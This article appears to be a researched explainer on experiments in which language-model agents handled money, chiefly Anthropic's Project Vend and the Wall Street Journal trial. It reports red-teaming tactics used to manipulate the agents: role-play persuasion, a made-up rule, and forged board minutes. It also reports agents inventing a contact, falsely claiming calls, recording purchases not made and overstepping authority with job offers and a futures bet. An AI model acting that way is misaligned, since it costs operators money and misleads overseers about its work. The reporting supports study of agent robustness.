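# Experiments that gave language-model agents real money: Project Vend, AI Village, Truth Terminal and their successors

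## What does it mean for an AI agent to hold money?

A language-model agent is a language model (the technology behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT) that acts over many steps through tools such as web search, email or a checkout system. Since 2024, several groups have run experiments in which such agents work with real money at stake. In Project Vend, Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, and Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents, had an agent run a snack shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Andon Labs had earlier tested agents in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, and later put agents in charge of a boutique in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. In AI Village, an experiment anyone can watch online, groups of agents raised donations for charity. Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on the social network X, became known for receiving a gift of bitcoin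 and promoting a joke cryptocurrency.

People who write about these projects tend to describe the agent as having a budget, making a profit or even becoming a millionaire, but these phrases cover very different arrangements. One agent could only ask a person to buy something, while another could use a company credit card. The arrangement determines how much an agent can lose, who can stop it, and what the operator (the person or organisation that sets up the agent and answers for it) has handed over.

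### One purchase, from request to payment

A language model takes in text and produces text. On its own it cannot open a web page or pay for anything. Developers therefore surround it with scaffolding, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and procedures that make a model work as an agent. An ordinary program within the scaffolding reads the model's output. When the output contains a request for a tool, such as a web search, the program runs the search and feeds the results back to the model as text. The model then writes its next step, and the cycle repeats.

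Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes in detail an office shop run by a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius. The operators gave Claudius a system prompt, which is an agent's standing instructions. They told it that it owned a vending machine and should make a profit by stocking products from wholesalers, that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, and that staff at Andon Labs would do physical work for an hourly fee.

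One Anthropic employee asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, and the agent quickly found two suppliers of Dutch goods. Such a request arrives as a message in Slack, the company's chat program. The scaffolding gives the model that message along with the system prompt. The model calls the search tool, reads the results, settles on a supplier and a price, and emails an order. The email goes to Andon Labs, which appears to the agent to be a wholesaler and whose employees come by from time to time to fill the refrigerator. The agent enters the price in the checkout system, and the employee takes a carton and pays at an iPad.

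The agent also had a tool for saving notes, such as the current balance and expected cash flow, and looking them up later. It needed this tool because a model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and the shop's full history would not have fit. An old order or promise that was neither in the notes nor still in the window could not affect the agent's next decision.

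No money passes through the agent at any point in this chain. Its balance is a number in a text, and even the starting sum is a placeholder in the prompt Anthropic published. Anthropic writes that the agent's email tool could not send real emails, whereas the software developer Simon Willison (Willison, in *Project Vend*) writes that someone intercepted and reviewed the emails before they reached the outside world. Anthropic's version deserves more weight because Anthropic ran the experiment and Willison was summarising it, but on either account a person had to handle the agent's order before anyone paid.

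In Anthropic's follow-up, *Project Vend* (December 2025), the agent had better tools. It could use a web browser to check prices and delivery times itself, and create payment links so that customers paid before it ordered. Anthropic still withheld a payment interface to make sure the agent checked with a person before each purchase.

### Four levels of spending authority

Spending authority is what an agent may buy, pay or promise without a person's approval. It has four levels, ranging from an agent that can only make requests to one that never needs approval.

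At the lowest level, the agent proposes purchases and a person pays for them, as in the office shop. The person can refuse a foolish order before any money is spent, but this protects the operator only to the extent that the person checks the orders. It also covers only purchases. Claudius set the checkout prices too, so it could sell an item below cost without needing a person to make a payment.

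An operator who doesn't want to approve every payment can let the agent spend up to a cap on its own and have a person decide on anything larger. The cap is more reliable if the payment system enforces it, because a payment above the limit then fails whatever the model writes. If the cap is only written in the system prompt, the model can overlook it or a customer can talk the model out of it. A cap on single purchases also doesn't limit how many the agent makes. With a $50 cap, an agent that makes the same bad $50 purchase forty times has spent $2,000.

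The third level is a company card and a budget. Andon Labs chose it for Andon Market, its San Francisco boutique. According to SFist (2026), the company signed a three-year lease and told an agent called Luna to create a shop with the corporate credit card, spend less than $100,000 and turn a profit. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reports that Luna decides what the shop sells and at what price. A budget limits the total loss, but one order can use up most of the budget unless the operator also caps the size of each order.

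Reports differ on how freely Luna can use the card. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told USA TODAY that apart from signing the lease the agent "has full autonomy". Moneywise repeats the remark but adds that the company's operations team still approves significant purchases. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's voice, mentions orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards that Luna researched and approved, and a "Board" that it consults when it runs into constraints, though an agent's description of its own independence is weak evidence. The accounts are consistent if Luna places routine orders alone and needs consent for large ones, which would make Andon Market a mixture of the card-and-budget and human-approval arrangements.

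At the highest level, the agent holds the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet. No card issuer or accounts department has to approve its payments, and anyone who has the key can move all the funds.

### Wallets, private keys and memecoins

A cryptocurrency is digital money. A network of computers, rather than a bank, records who owns it in a shared ledger called the blockchain. A cryptocurrency wallet works as an account that its holder uses to send and receive funds. According to *Crypto Asset Custody Basics for Retail Investors*, published by the SEC, the American securities regulator, the wallet contains private keys rather than coins. The coins are entries in the ledger.

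Each private key has a matching public key, to which anyone can send funds, much as anyone can pay into a bank account whose number they know. Moving the funds out requires the private key, a long string of letters and digits that works like a password. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, warns in *Storing Crypto Assets* that an owner who loses the key, or has it stolen, might lose access to the assets. The network checks only that the key fits, not whether the rightful owner, a thief or a piece of software is using it.

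An operator can therefore give an agent real control of funds by connecting it to a tool that holds the key and signs transfers when the model calls it. If the operator builds a cap or an approval step into that tool, the agent drops back to one of the lower levels. Without such a limit, one mistaken call can empty the wallet.

Cryptocurrency payments are usually harder to recover than credit card payments. A credit card company has a process for disputing a purchase, and the law gives cardholders some protection. According to the FTC, the American consumer protection agency, cryptocurrency payments typically come with neither, and the payer can usually recover the money only if the recipient returns it. This is because no intermediary can cancel a transfer once the network has confirmed it.

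Some of the money in these experiments is in memecoins, cryptocurrency tokens whose price depends on attention, with no business behind them. The most relevant here is Goatseus Maximus (GOAT), which someone minted as an ode to Truth Terminal, according to The Information. The bot then promoted it. The market value of such a holding is a poor guide to what its owner could spend, because the price depends on new buyers continuing to arrive and a large sale can push it down.

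### Four questions to ask of any agent with money

The level of authority is only part of what a reader needs to know about a case. Four questions bring out the rest.

Custody of money means being able to move it (technical control) and owning it (legal control). An agent may have a little technical control and no legal control. Andon Labs signed the lease for Andon Market and, according to Fortune (2026), formally employs the staff that Luna chose. The gap between apparent and actual control was wider with Truth Terminal. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024) recounts that the venture capitalist sent about $50,000 in bitcoin to a wallet the bot had posted. But the bot's maker, Andy Ayrey, wrote that he managed the wallet himself, according to the cryptocurrency encyclopedia IQ.wiki. IQ.wiki is not a strong source, but its account agrees with Ayrey's admission,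 reported by Protos, that the bot often relies on human discretion. The AI Village agents had no custody. One of them explained in a post for the 2026 fundraiser, AI Village (2026), that donations went directly to the medical charity MSF and that the agents did not handle the funds.

An agent acting alone can make payments, but it can also commit its operator by quoting a price, granting a refund or offering someone a job. Fortune reports that the lead agent at the Stockholm café advertised for a barista, held telephone interviews and made job offers without a person deciding. No money moves when an agent makes such an offer, but it leads to wages. A spending control is anything that limits what the agent can do alone, such as a cap, an approval step or a supervising agent that has to agree first. Anthropic tried a supervising agent in the later phase of Project Vend, using a second copy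 of the same underlying model as chief executive.

A model receives its operator's instructions and a stranger's message in the same form, as text in its context window. This can expose an agent to social engineering, in which someone uses persuasion, false claims or forged documents to get it to act against its task. Sometimes the operator invites such attempts in order to find the system's weaknesses, a practice called red teaming. Anthropic's employees did this to Claudius over Slack, half in fun, and Anthropic later gave reporters at the Wall Street Journal access to the agent for the same purpose. AI Village instead restricted who could talk to its agents. *Season 1 Recap* (Tekofsky) describes the agents sharing a chat room with the public in 2025, and *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) reports that only agents could use the chat by the next fundraiser. Even with a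 closed chat room, an agent that searches the web or reads email still takes in text written by strangers.

Two agents with the same budget can carry quite different risks, because some mistakes are easier to undo than others. A shop can correct a wrong price in a minute and may be able to return unwanted stock. It can't recover a snack that the agent gave away, but the loss is small. A three-year lease binds the company long after the agent that needed the premises has been taken off the job, and a cryptocurrency transfer to a stranger is usually final.

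### The main cases

The table below combines different kinds of sums. Truth Terminal's bitcoin was a gift, Andon Market's $100,000 was a spending limit, and the AI Village figures are donations. AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026) reports $1,481 for one charity and $503 for another in 2025, then $510 from 17 donors in 2026. AI Digest, which runs the Village, is a project of the American charity Sage, according to its funding appeal, *Interactive AI explainers and demos, including the Agent Village*. Anthropic's two accounts of Project Vend give no starting balance. For the Stockholm café, Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs on the stock that the agent, Mona, ordered for the kitchen.

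| Case | Date | Operator | Sum | Spending authority | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal | From July 2024 | Andy Ayrey | About $50,000 in bitcoin | Ayrey managed the wallet | Protos, IQ.wiki |
| Project Vend, office shops | 2025 | Anthropic and Andon Labs | – | Agent proposed, a person paid | Anthropic |
| Project Vend, Wall Street Journal newsroom | 2025 | Anthropic and Andon Labs | – | Reporters tested the setups of both office phases | Anthropic |
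| AI Village, first charity drive | 2025 | AI Digest | $1,984 raised | None over the donations | Tekofsky |
| AI Village, second charity drive | From April 2026 | AI Digest | $510 raised | None over the donations | AI Digest |
| Andon Market, San Francisco | 2026 | Andon Labs | $100,000 limit | Company card and budget; staff approved significant purchases | SFist, Moneywise |
| Café, Stockholm | 2026 | Andon Labs | – | Agent ordered stock | Willison |

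## How did Claude run a shop in Anthropic's office?

Project Vend grew out of Vending-Bench, a simulated business in which other language models play the suppliers. Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, the founders of Andon Labs, wanted to try the same thing with real goods. In *Reality*, a Latent Space podcast interview, they recall keeping almost all of the code, replacing the simulated sales with real ones and finishing a first version in about three days. They expected vandals to damage a machine in a public place, so they took the idea to Anthropic. They already tested models for the company, and it gave them space in its San Francisco office.

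The founders expected the agent to study which snacks sold, order more of those and try a few new ones. But customers could also message it on Slack, and they soon ordered whatever they could think of. Anthropic learned the most about the agent from these special orders, which also caused the agent's biggest loss.

### The terms of the job

The first phase lasted from 13 March to 17 April 2025, according to *Нейросеть за прилавком* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. In the system prompt, Anthropic told Claudius to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy. Each slot in the machine held about ten products and the storeroom held about 30 of each, so Anthropic told Claudius not to order much more than that. Claudius could ask Andon Labs questions without paying the hourly fee. Anthropic also told it to keep its messages short and said it could sell things other than ordinary office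 snacks.

The agent, Claudius, decided the rest, including what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder or drop a product and how to answer customers. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top, and Vedomosti points out that it had no locks. Customers paid by phone and helped themselves, so Claudius had no way of noticing a theft.

The agent was also told that it was communicating by email when it was using Slack. Its bank account was really an entry in Andon Labs' own database, Backlund explained in another podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*. The balance went up when customers paid. Staff reviewed any large purchase before making it, and Backlund said they let most of them through but would have refused something like a $6,000 metal cube.

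In *What Is Claude?*, New Yorker reporter Lewis-Kraus writes that routing the agent's orders through Andon Labs proved to be a justified precaution. As an example of what such a check can catch, Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that staff once stopped a message from the agent to someone at MIT. The agent was offering a budget of $1 million for advanced language-processing algorithms to restock its vending machine.

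The customers were real, but they worked for the company that made the model, and many of them wanted to see what it would take to make it misbehave. Petersson thinks this made the office shop less realistic than the simulation, at least as a guide to how an agent would do among people who didn't know that an AI ran the machine. Backlund disagrees because he thinks people will try to trick any agent they can chat with, in any setting. If Petersson is right, the losses described below overstate what an ordinary shop would lose, but only if its customers can't chat with the agent or don't know it's an AI.

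### Good at finding things, bad at charging for them

Claudius was a capable buyer. It quickly found suppliers when asked for foreign or specialist products, and when an employee suggested taking pre-orders, it announced a "Custom Concierge" service to the whole office. It also refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. Lewis-Kraus mentions one employee who asked for methamphetamine and another who wanted broadswords and flails. Claudius politely turned down the weapons as unsuitable for a vending machine.

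Claudius did not use the same skill to make money. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online in the United States. Claudius could have made up to $85 on the order, but it replied that it would keep the request in mind for future inventory decisions.

Claudius hardly adjusted its everyday prices to demand. It raised a price because of high demand only once that month, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a Sumo Citrus, a type of mandarin. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff refrigerator that held the same drink for free, and continued after a customer pointed this out. For a time it also told customters to send payments to an account it had invented on the mobile payment service Venmo, although it had a working account there.

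The shop's largest loss came from tungsten cubes, small blocks of very dense metal that some people in the technology industry keep on their desks. An employee asked for one as a joke, others wanted one too, and Claudius began to take orders for what it called specialty metal items. It quoted prices without finding out what the cubes cost, then bought a large number and sold them for less than it had paid. Anthropic identifies this purchase as the cause of the steepest fall in the shop's net value, and Lewis-Kraus puts the fall at 17% in a single day in April. The people who handled the agent's orders didn't prevent the purchase, since buying a product that customers had asked for wasn't obviously wrong. The mistake was the selling price, which Claudius set alone.

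Claudius lost money more steadily through discounts. Employees talked it into issuing discount codes, then persuaded it to apply them to prices it had already quoted to other people. Some made up codes, and one person got 100% off. Claudius also gave away a bag of crisps, a tungsten cube and other goods. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests its models, recalled in CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* that a member of his team got $200 out of the agent by claiming it had already promised a discount.

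Claudius could recognise the problem when someone explained it. An employee asked why it offered Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius agreed that this was an excellent point and later announced that it would simplify its prices and abolish discount codes. Within days it was offering the codes again. Claudius could draw only on its notes and the recent conversation, and Anthropic counts learning and memory among its main difficulties in this phase.

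Backlund and Petersson also saw agents budget poorly at the real shops they ran for AI companies. One agent tried to buy five items at about $500 each. The order failed because the account held only about $1,600, so the agent bought three and left itself with roughly $100. It had just received a reminder that it was short of money. Backlund had the impression that models at the time had no sense of saving money for later, although the shopkeeper's instructions mention bankruptcy.

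### The blue blazer

On the afternoon of 31 March, during the first phase, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with Sarah at Andon Labs, but nobody of that name worked there. When an Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to look for other restocking services. Overnight, it claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home address of the cartoon family the Simpsons, in person to sign its contract with Andon Labs. Anthropic reports no financial loss from the episode.

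Lewis-Kraus reports that Claudius had complained to Andon Labs' management about an employee's unprofessional tone, and claimed to have phoned the main office to escalate the matter. Backlund told it that it had probably hallucinated the call, because Andon Labs had no main office. The complaint may have been about Backlund himself, who told The Cognitive Revolution that he used to answer the agent's formal business messages with very short ones, as people do on Slack.

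The next morning Claudius announced that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything, and the agent tried to send a series of emails to Anthropic's security staff. Then it noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes described a meeting with security that never happened, in which it learned that someone had modified it as a joke to believe it was a person. It gave this explanation to the employees and went back to selling snacks.

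Anthropic does not know what set this off or why it ended. The company admits the setup was somewhat deceptive, since messages went through Slack rather than email, as the agent found out. It worries more about how quickly Claudius turned against its partner than about the blazer. The office shop could not have changed suppliers without help, but an agent with real email and a real budget might cancel a contract over a quarrel that never happened. Anthropic adds that if many businesses used agents built on similar models, those agents might go wrong in similar ways at the same time.

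In a more famous story of this kind, the agent drafted an urgent report to the FBI about a $2 daily fee, but that happened in the simulation, not in the office. Newer models seem less prone to such confusion. Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist at the University of Cambridge, said in Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* that earlier models often failed to realise they were an AI, while those of early 2026 had a good grasp of their situation.

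### What changed in phase two

Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run an office vending business, but it thought most of the failures could be fixed. In December 2025 it published the results of the next round, in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic improved the instructions, the tools and the organisation around the model, but did not train a model for shopkeeping or add any special defences against manipulation. The shop, which Claudius named "Vendings and Stuff", gained a second machine in San Francisco and new ones in New York and London.

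One of the changes helped Claudius handle many customers at once. Ten employees might be writing to it in separate conversations, and a single agent had to switch between them while keeping track of every unfinished order. Andon Labs therefore ran several copies in parallel, each with the context of its own conversation and some shared memory, so that customers still seemed to be dealing with one shopkeeper.

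The table lists the other main changes with Anthropic's judgement of each, where it gives one.

| Change | Purpose | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Customer relationship software | Keep track of customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders | No separate verdict |
| Purchase costs always visible in the inventory | Prevent sales below cost | No separate verdict |
| Web browser and deeper search | Compare suppliers, prices and delivery times | Helped a lot |
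| Payment links | Collect the money before ordering | No separate verdict |
| Required checks before quoting | Replace guesses with researched prices and dates | Among the most effective changes |
| Clothius, an agent for merchandise | Design and order custom products | Fairly successful |
| Seymour Cash, an agent acting as chief executive | Impose financial discipline | Little help, perhaps a hindrance |
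| Stronger prompts | Reduce unwise discounts | Helped |

In the first phase, Claudius answered product requests at once, usually with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In the second, its prompt required it to check the cost and delivery time with its research tools before answering. It then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but the shop could keep to them. Anthropic compares this to bureaucracy in a human company, where checklists preserve what people have learned from earlier mistakes. The comparison fits Claudius particularly well because it had earlier agreed to stop giving discounts and then started again within days, and a procedure in the prompt remains in place even when the agent forgets.

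Showing the model its purchase costs is an even simpler fix. It can hardly avoid selling below cost if it can't see the cost, and Vedomosti blames the designers rather than the agent for this part of the tungsten losses. Payment links dealt with a different risk, because once a customer has paid for a special order, the shop no longer depends on them to collect it.

Clothius took over the T-shirts, hats and other branded goods that employees kept asking for. It could put an image on a product to a customer's specification and order it. Its bestseller was an Anthropic stress ball, and many of its products made a decent profit, although hats with the shop's own name sold for very little and Anthropic isn't sure why. It also sold some kinds of tungsten cube at a profit, which became much easier after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could engrave the cubes itself, so the agent was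 only partly responsible for the improvement. Anthropic partly attributes Clothius's success to a clear division of labour, which left Claudius free to sell food and drink.

It is hard to tell how much each change contributed, because Anthropic changed the models, tools, prompts and number of shops over the same months and kept no unchanged shop for comparison. Anthropic also says that its employees had grown tired of pressing Claudius for discounts, which must have helped the margins regardless of any improvement in the agent. Its judgements in the table are plausible and come from people who watched the shop closely, but they aren't measurements.

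### Seymour Cash's record

Anthropic gave Claudius a manager, Seymour Cash, to pressure it to perform. Petersson says the designers told the agent, in very strong terms, to behave like a capitalist and put profit first. Seymour set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report to it in a Slack channel for the two agents. In one message Seymour wrote that all financial decisions required its approval and that nothing should sell at a margin below 50%.

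Graham told CBS News that having the two agents negotiate and settle on a price for the customer was a solution to the early scams. The figures Anthropic later published are less favorable. After Seymour arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. Seymour also turned down more than a hundred requests from Claudius to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many.

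Meanwhile refunds tripled and store credits doubled. These can cost a shop more than discounts do: 10% off a $20 item costs $2, while refunding it costs the full $20. Anthropic has not published the sums involved, so we can't tell whether Seymour saved more on discounts than it lost on refunds and credits. Anthropic thinks the business may have started to make money despite having Seymour as chief executive.

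Seymour, the agent whose job was to watch the finances, was not reliable with numbers either. In the message about margins, it gave the shop's revenue for the quarter as $2,649.20, against a target of $15,000, and the remaining gap as $12,287.25. The correct gap is $12,350.80, which is $63.55 more. No one has reported any harm from the error, but a spreadsheet would have done the subtraction correctly.

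According to Backlund, Seymour approved so many requests because Claudius talked it out of its initial strictness about margins. Claudius would say that a particular customer was in a difficult situation and deserved a discount, and Seymour would agree to make an exception. The longer the two talked, the more their views converged. Both ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic found that Seymour had many of Claudius's blind spots. Some nights they talked until morning, and staff arrived to find long exchanges about "eternal transcendence". In one of these, Seymour celebrated earning $527 and having an infinite pipeline of business on four continents, although the shops were on only two.

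Andon Labs had to pay for the computing these conversations used. Stronger prompts eventually stopped most of them.

### Onions, a security guard and an election

Employees kept testing the shop in phase two, but no longer by asking for discounts. Some tried to buy gold bars below the market price to resell them. The most instructive tests did not begin with a purchase.

A product engineer asked whether Claudius would agree in advance on a price for a large amount of onions in January. Seymour was enthusiastic and drew up the terms. It had found wholesale prices between $0.50 and $0.80 a pound and chose a middle estimate of $0.65. For 400 pounds, that came to $260. The engineer would buy the onions directly from a supplier in January. If the price was above $0.65 by then, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if it was below, the engineer would pay the shop.

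Under this contract, the shop and the engineer would have exchanged only money, not onions. At a January price of $0.80, the shop would have owed the engineer $60, and at $0.50 it would have received $60. If the price had doubled to $1.30, it would have owed $260. Seymour charged nothing for taking on that risk, so the deal was a bet on the price of onions. It was also illegal under the Onion Futures Act, an American law of 1958. Another employee pointed this out, and Seymour cancelled the plan and apologized.

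On another occasion, an employee reported seeing several people take items from the refrigerator without paying. Claudius first proposed messaging the thieves to ask for the money, although it didn't know who they were. Then it offered the employee a job as its security officer at $10 an hour. Someone else explained that it had no authority to hire anyone and that the wage was well below California's minimum. Claudius dropped the idea and said the chief executive would have had to approve it anyway.

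Before the chief executive was called Seymour, Claudius organised a vote to choose its name. According to Petersson, one employee claimed to have heard from Tim Cook, the head of Apple, that all 164,000 Apple employees supported one name, and Claudius added 164,000 votes. Anthropic reports that another employee said, without evidence, that their whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", which a colleague called Mihir had suggested. Claudius accepted that too. The same employee then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir". Claudius lost track of what the vote was about and announced that Mihir was now the actual chief executive.

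Accounts differ slightly on how his term ended, but in neither did the agent correct the mistake itself. Petersson remembers that the human chief executive resigned the next day, while Anthropic says the people overseeing the project had to take back control and give the post to Seymour.

Anthropic still had a person check each purchase in phase two, but this did little to help in these three cases, which began with a contract, a job offer and a title, not purchases. The shop avoided committing itself to the contract only because a colleague happened to know about onion futures. The operators had not planned for this help, and an ordinary shop might not have had it.

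### What the profit figures leave out

Anthropic's charts for phase two show that weeks with a negative margin became rare across all the shops combined. Anthropic presents this as a clear improvement, and the shop had become much better at ordinary business with honest customers. But Anthropic also admits in the same report that the business could not yet reliably profit from even its most popular items.

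The shop's profit figures may not include all of its costs. Anthropic has not published a full list of the costs behind the charts, and its account of them mentions neither human labour nor the cost of running the models. People delivered the goods, filled the shelves and reviewed the purchases. Others at Anthropic and Andon Labs wrote the software, revised the prompts and intervened in the situations described above. Every message, including those Claudius and Seymour exchanged at night, used computing that someone had to pay for. Anthropic also provided the shop's space, and Andon Labs bought the laser etching machine. The system prompt mentioned an hourly fee for Andon Labs' work, but Anthropic does not say whether the profit figures include it.

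Such costs could easily determine whether a business this small made a profit. Seymour once congratulated Claudius on a day's revenue of $408.75, about twice the target. At the 50% margin Seymour demanded, that would leave $204 after the cost of the goods, and paying one person $25 an hour for eight hours would take $200 of it. At that margin, even meeting the full quarterly target of $15,000 would have left only $7,500 to pay for three months of restocking, supervision and computing in as many as three cities.

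After phase one, Anthropic argued that AI middle managers were plausibly on the horizon. It said better tools and models could fix many of Claudius's failures, and that an AI manager wouldn't have to be perfect, only match human performance at a lower cost in some cases. Phase two supports the claim about tools, since the agent sourced products and set prices much more reliably once it had them. But it doesn't show whether an AI manager would cost less, because that would require knowing how much all the human help was worth.

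The Decoder, a technology news site, accepts that the shop became profitable but argues that the path there exposed deep flaws in the autonomy of current agents. This criticism has considerable merit. The required checks and the purchase costs that the model could no longer overlook both worked by taking a decision away from it. Adding a second agent to supply judgement worked least well.

Backlund conceded to The Cognitive Revolution that a fixed algorithm could run a vending business tolerably well by tracking what sells and ordering automatically. He thinks a language model becomes useful for building relationships with suppliers, negotiating lower prices and expanding to new locations. By that standard, breaking even on soft drinks would be weak evidence that an agent is useful. Finding a supplier for an obscure Dutch drink on request, or designing a stress ball, is better evidence, because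 a simple reordering program could do neither.

Anthropic acknowledges that the agents still needed a great deal of human support and that a wide gap remains between a capable agent and a completely robust one. It suspects that many of the problems come from training models to be helpful, which led Claudius to do business like a friend who wants to be nice. Anthropic also lent the agent to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom to see how the shop would fare among people outside the company.

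### The shops in 2026

The office shops stayed open after Anthropic's report, and most of the large AI companies now have their own machine, according to Petersson. In the 2026 interview with Latent Space, the founders said the agents now run on a newer Sonnet model. Claudius handles daily requests, while Seymour takes on new projects, such as a mystery box. They said Claudius also sets prices too low less often, so it has less need for a manager to stop it. One of the podcast's hosts called the business profitable, and the founders did not object, but they gave no figures.

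The agents can now also buy things themselves by operating the checkout pages of sites such as Amazon, which they could not do in phase two because they had no means of paying. The founders do not say whether a person still approves each order. They describe a case in which the agents failed to coordinate. Seymour told Claudius not to buy a certain item because Seymour would buy it. Claudius had already started the checkout, did not read the message in time and cheerfully reported that it had placed the order. Seymour replied that this was the third time Claudius had ignored its instructions and that they would have to talk about Claudius's job.

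Petersson has become very confident about the vending machines. In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he said that the original machine was doing so well after six months that it had become "a bit boring", and that he doubts humans could do much better. Petersson sells this technology, and the six-month mark came before Anthropic published its report on the onions and the impostor. A set of accounts would make his claim easier to judge.

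His company's own demonstration gives some reason for caution. Before a conference in June 2026, Andon Labs had a sister agent called Vendo buy supplies for the attendees while about 25 journalists at Fortune sent it requests. Vendo resisted a forged letter on hotel stationery, which the Claudius of 2025 might not have done. But it lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and ordered everything in a rush the night before. The goods arrived just in time. Petersson told Lichtenberg that the agent does very well with a single task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred at once. The same difficulty had led Andon Labs to run several copies of Claudius in parallel.

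## What happened when reporters tried to cheat the shopkeeper?

By autumn 2025, Anthropic's employees had been trying to trick Claudius for months and were losing interest. Anthropic wanted new people to try in a place it did not control, so it offered the agent to a newspaper.

Joanna Stern, a technology columnist, accepted in mid-November and ran the trial in her newsroom for three weeks. She describes it in The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025). She also stocked the shelves, logged the deliveries and, for the first week, approved the agent's purchases.

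### A cabinet on the honour system

The shop was a cabinet with a large refrigerator bolted to its side and a touch screen for payments. Andon Labs supplied the hardware and software. The doors had no locks and the shelves had no sensors, so Stern fixed a security camera on top and otherwise relied on her colleagues' honesty. Claudius received a record of a sale only if the customer tapped the item on the screen and paid, and its only information about stock was what Stern recorded.

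Claudius started with a balance of $1,000. Stern does not say whose money it was. Journalists asked for products on Slack, and the agent searched the web, compared offers and added the ones it chose to an inventory dashboard. In the first version, a person had to approve every purchase, but in the second the agent could place single orders of up to $80 on its own. In Anthropic's offices, by contrast, it still had to check with a person before buying anything. Claudius set the prices in both versions, and a new price went straight to the touch screen.

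### The first week

Version one ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model from the first office phase. At first only a handful of colleagues could write to it, and it was strict with them. It refused to order a PlayStation 5 under any conditions. It also turned down cigarettes, citing the need for a licence and age checks, and raised concerns about selling underwear in an office.

Then the newsroom opened the Slack channel to nearly 70 journalists, and Claudius gave way more and more as they negotiated. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, spent hours trying to convince it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962 in the basement of Moscow State University. After more than 140 messages, Claudius accepted the role and announced an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All", two hours on the coming Monday when everything in the machine would be free. Claudius's task was to make a profit, but it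 presented the giveaway as research into how a market behaves without prices.

The giveaway was supposed to end that day, but Rob Barry, the newspaper's director of data journalism, got Claudius to extend it indefinitely. He told the agent that it was violating a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Barry had made up the rule, which would have had no bearing on prices even if it were real. Claudius complied and set every price to zero.

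Around the same time, someone talked Claudius into buying a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes". It also bought a live betta fish and several bottles of Manischewitz, a sweet kosher wine. All of them arrived, and Claudius gave them away. During the trial it also offered to buy stun guns, pepper spray, and the cigarettes and underwear it had earlier refused, and it nearly obtained fresh emu eggs. One morning Stern found a colleague searching the side of the machine for cash because Claudius had told her it had left some there.

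### Who approved the PlayStation?

Stern writes that Claudius approved the purchase of the PlayStation, but she also writes that she had to approve each purchase herself in version one. The PlayStation, the fish and the wine all date from the first week. If the newsroom followed that rule, Claudius could not have bought any of them without Stern's consent.

She does not explain why she agreed, and she mentions no purchase that she refused. She was testing the agent for an article, and a refusal would have cut short the most interesting part of the test. Agreeing was reasonable for a journalist, but a shop's owner would have had good reason to refuse. The PlayStation purchase is therefore weak evidence of how well human approval works when the approver wants to protect the money.

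Readers of the story could easily miss this. To Vima, a Greek newspaper that republished the article, left out the list of Claudius's duties, where Stern mentions her role, so its readers learn that Claudius approved the purchases but not that a person did too. Wilkins mentions the approval step in *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine* but presents the trial as a test of the latest version of Claude, although the agent that ordered the PlayStation ran on a model that Anthropic had already replaced in its own shop.

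Claudius set the prices to zero without needing anyone's approval, despite its instruction to generate profits, and the change took effect on the touch screen at once. The free snacks are therefore better evidence than the PlayStation of what the agent would do on its own authority.

### The forged board papers

After a week, the newsroom switched to version two, which ran on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 and added Seymour Cash, the supervising agent that Anthropic had used as chief executive in its offices. Stern could read the two agents' private chat about the business. Seymour wrote in it that it had stopped the free promotion and was waiting for sales.

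For a while the new arrangement worked, and Claudius refused to cut prices and turned down special requests. The Wall Street Journal gives no sales figures for this period, so it is unclear whether the shop was making money or had only stopped giving its stock away.

Long, who had tried in the first week to make the agent forget what it was, then came back with documents. The first was a PDF that supposedly proved the shop was a public-benefit corporation registered in Delaware, a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to profit. The shop's stated purpose included "fun, joy and excitement" among the newspaper's employees, which gave the agent a legal reason to believe that its job had never been only about profit.

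Long had also forged the minutes of a board meeting, listing people from the Slack channel as board members. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's authority to approve decisions and temporarily halted all for-profit vending. Stern thought the document was obviously AI-generated.

Both agents were suspicious at first. Claudius warned Seymour that the minutes appeared to be fabricated and that someone was trying to usurp its authority. Seymour told Claudius not to follow any instructions based on the minutes without verification. It wanted Long to get one of four named colleagues to confirm that the meeting had taken place, and it wanted the minutes exposed as a fake if she couldn't. The messages Stern published show that The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish* is wrong to describe both agents as accepting the resolution without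 question.

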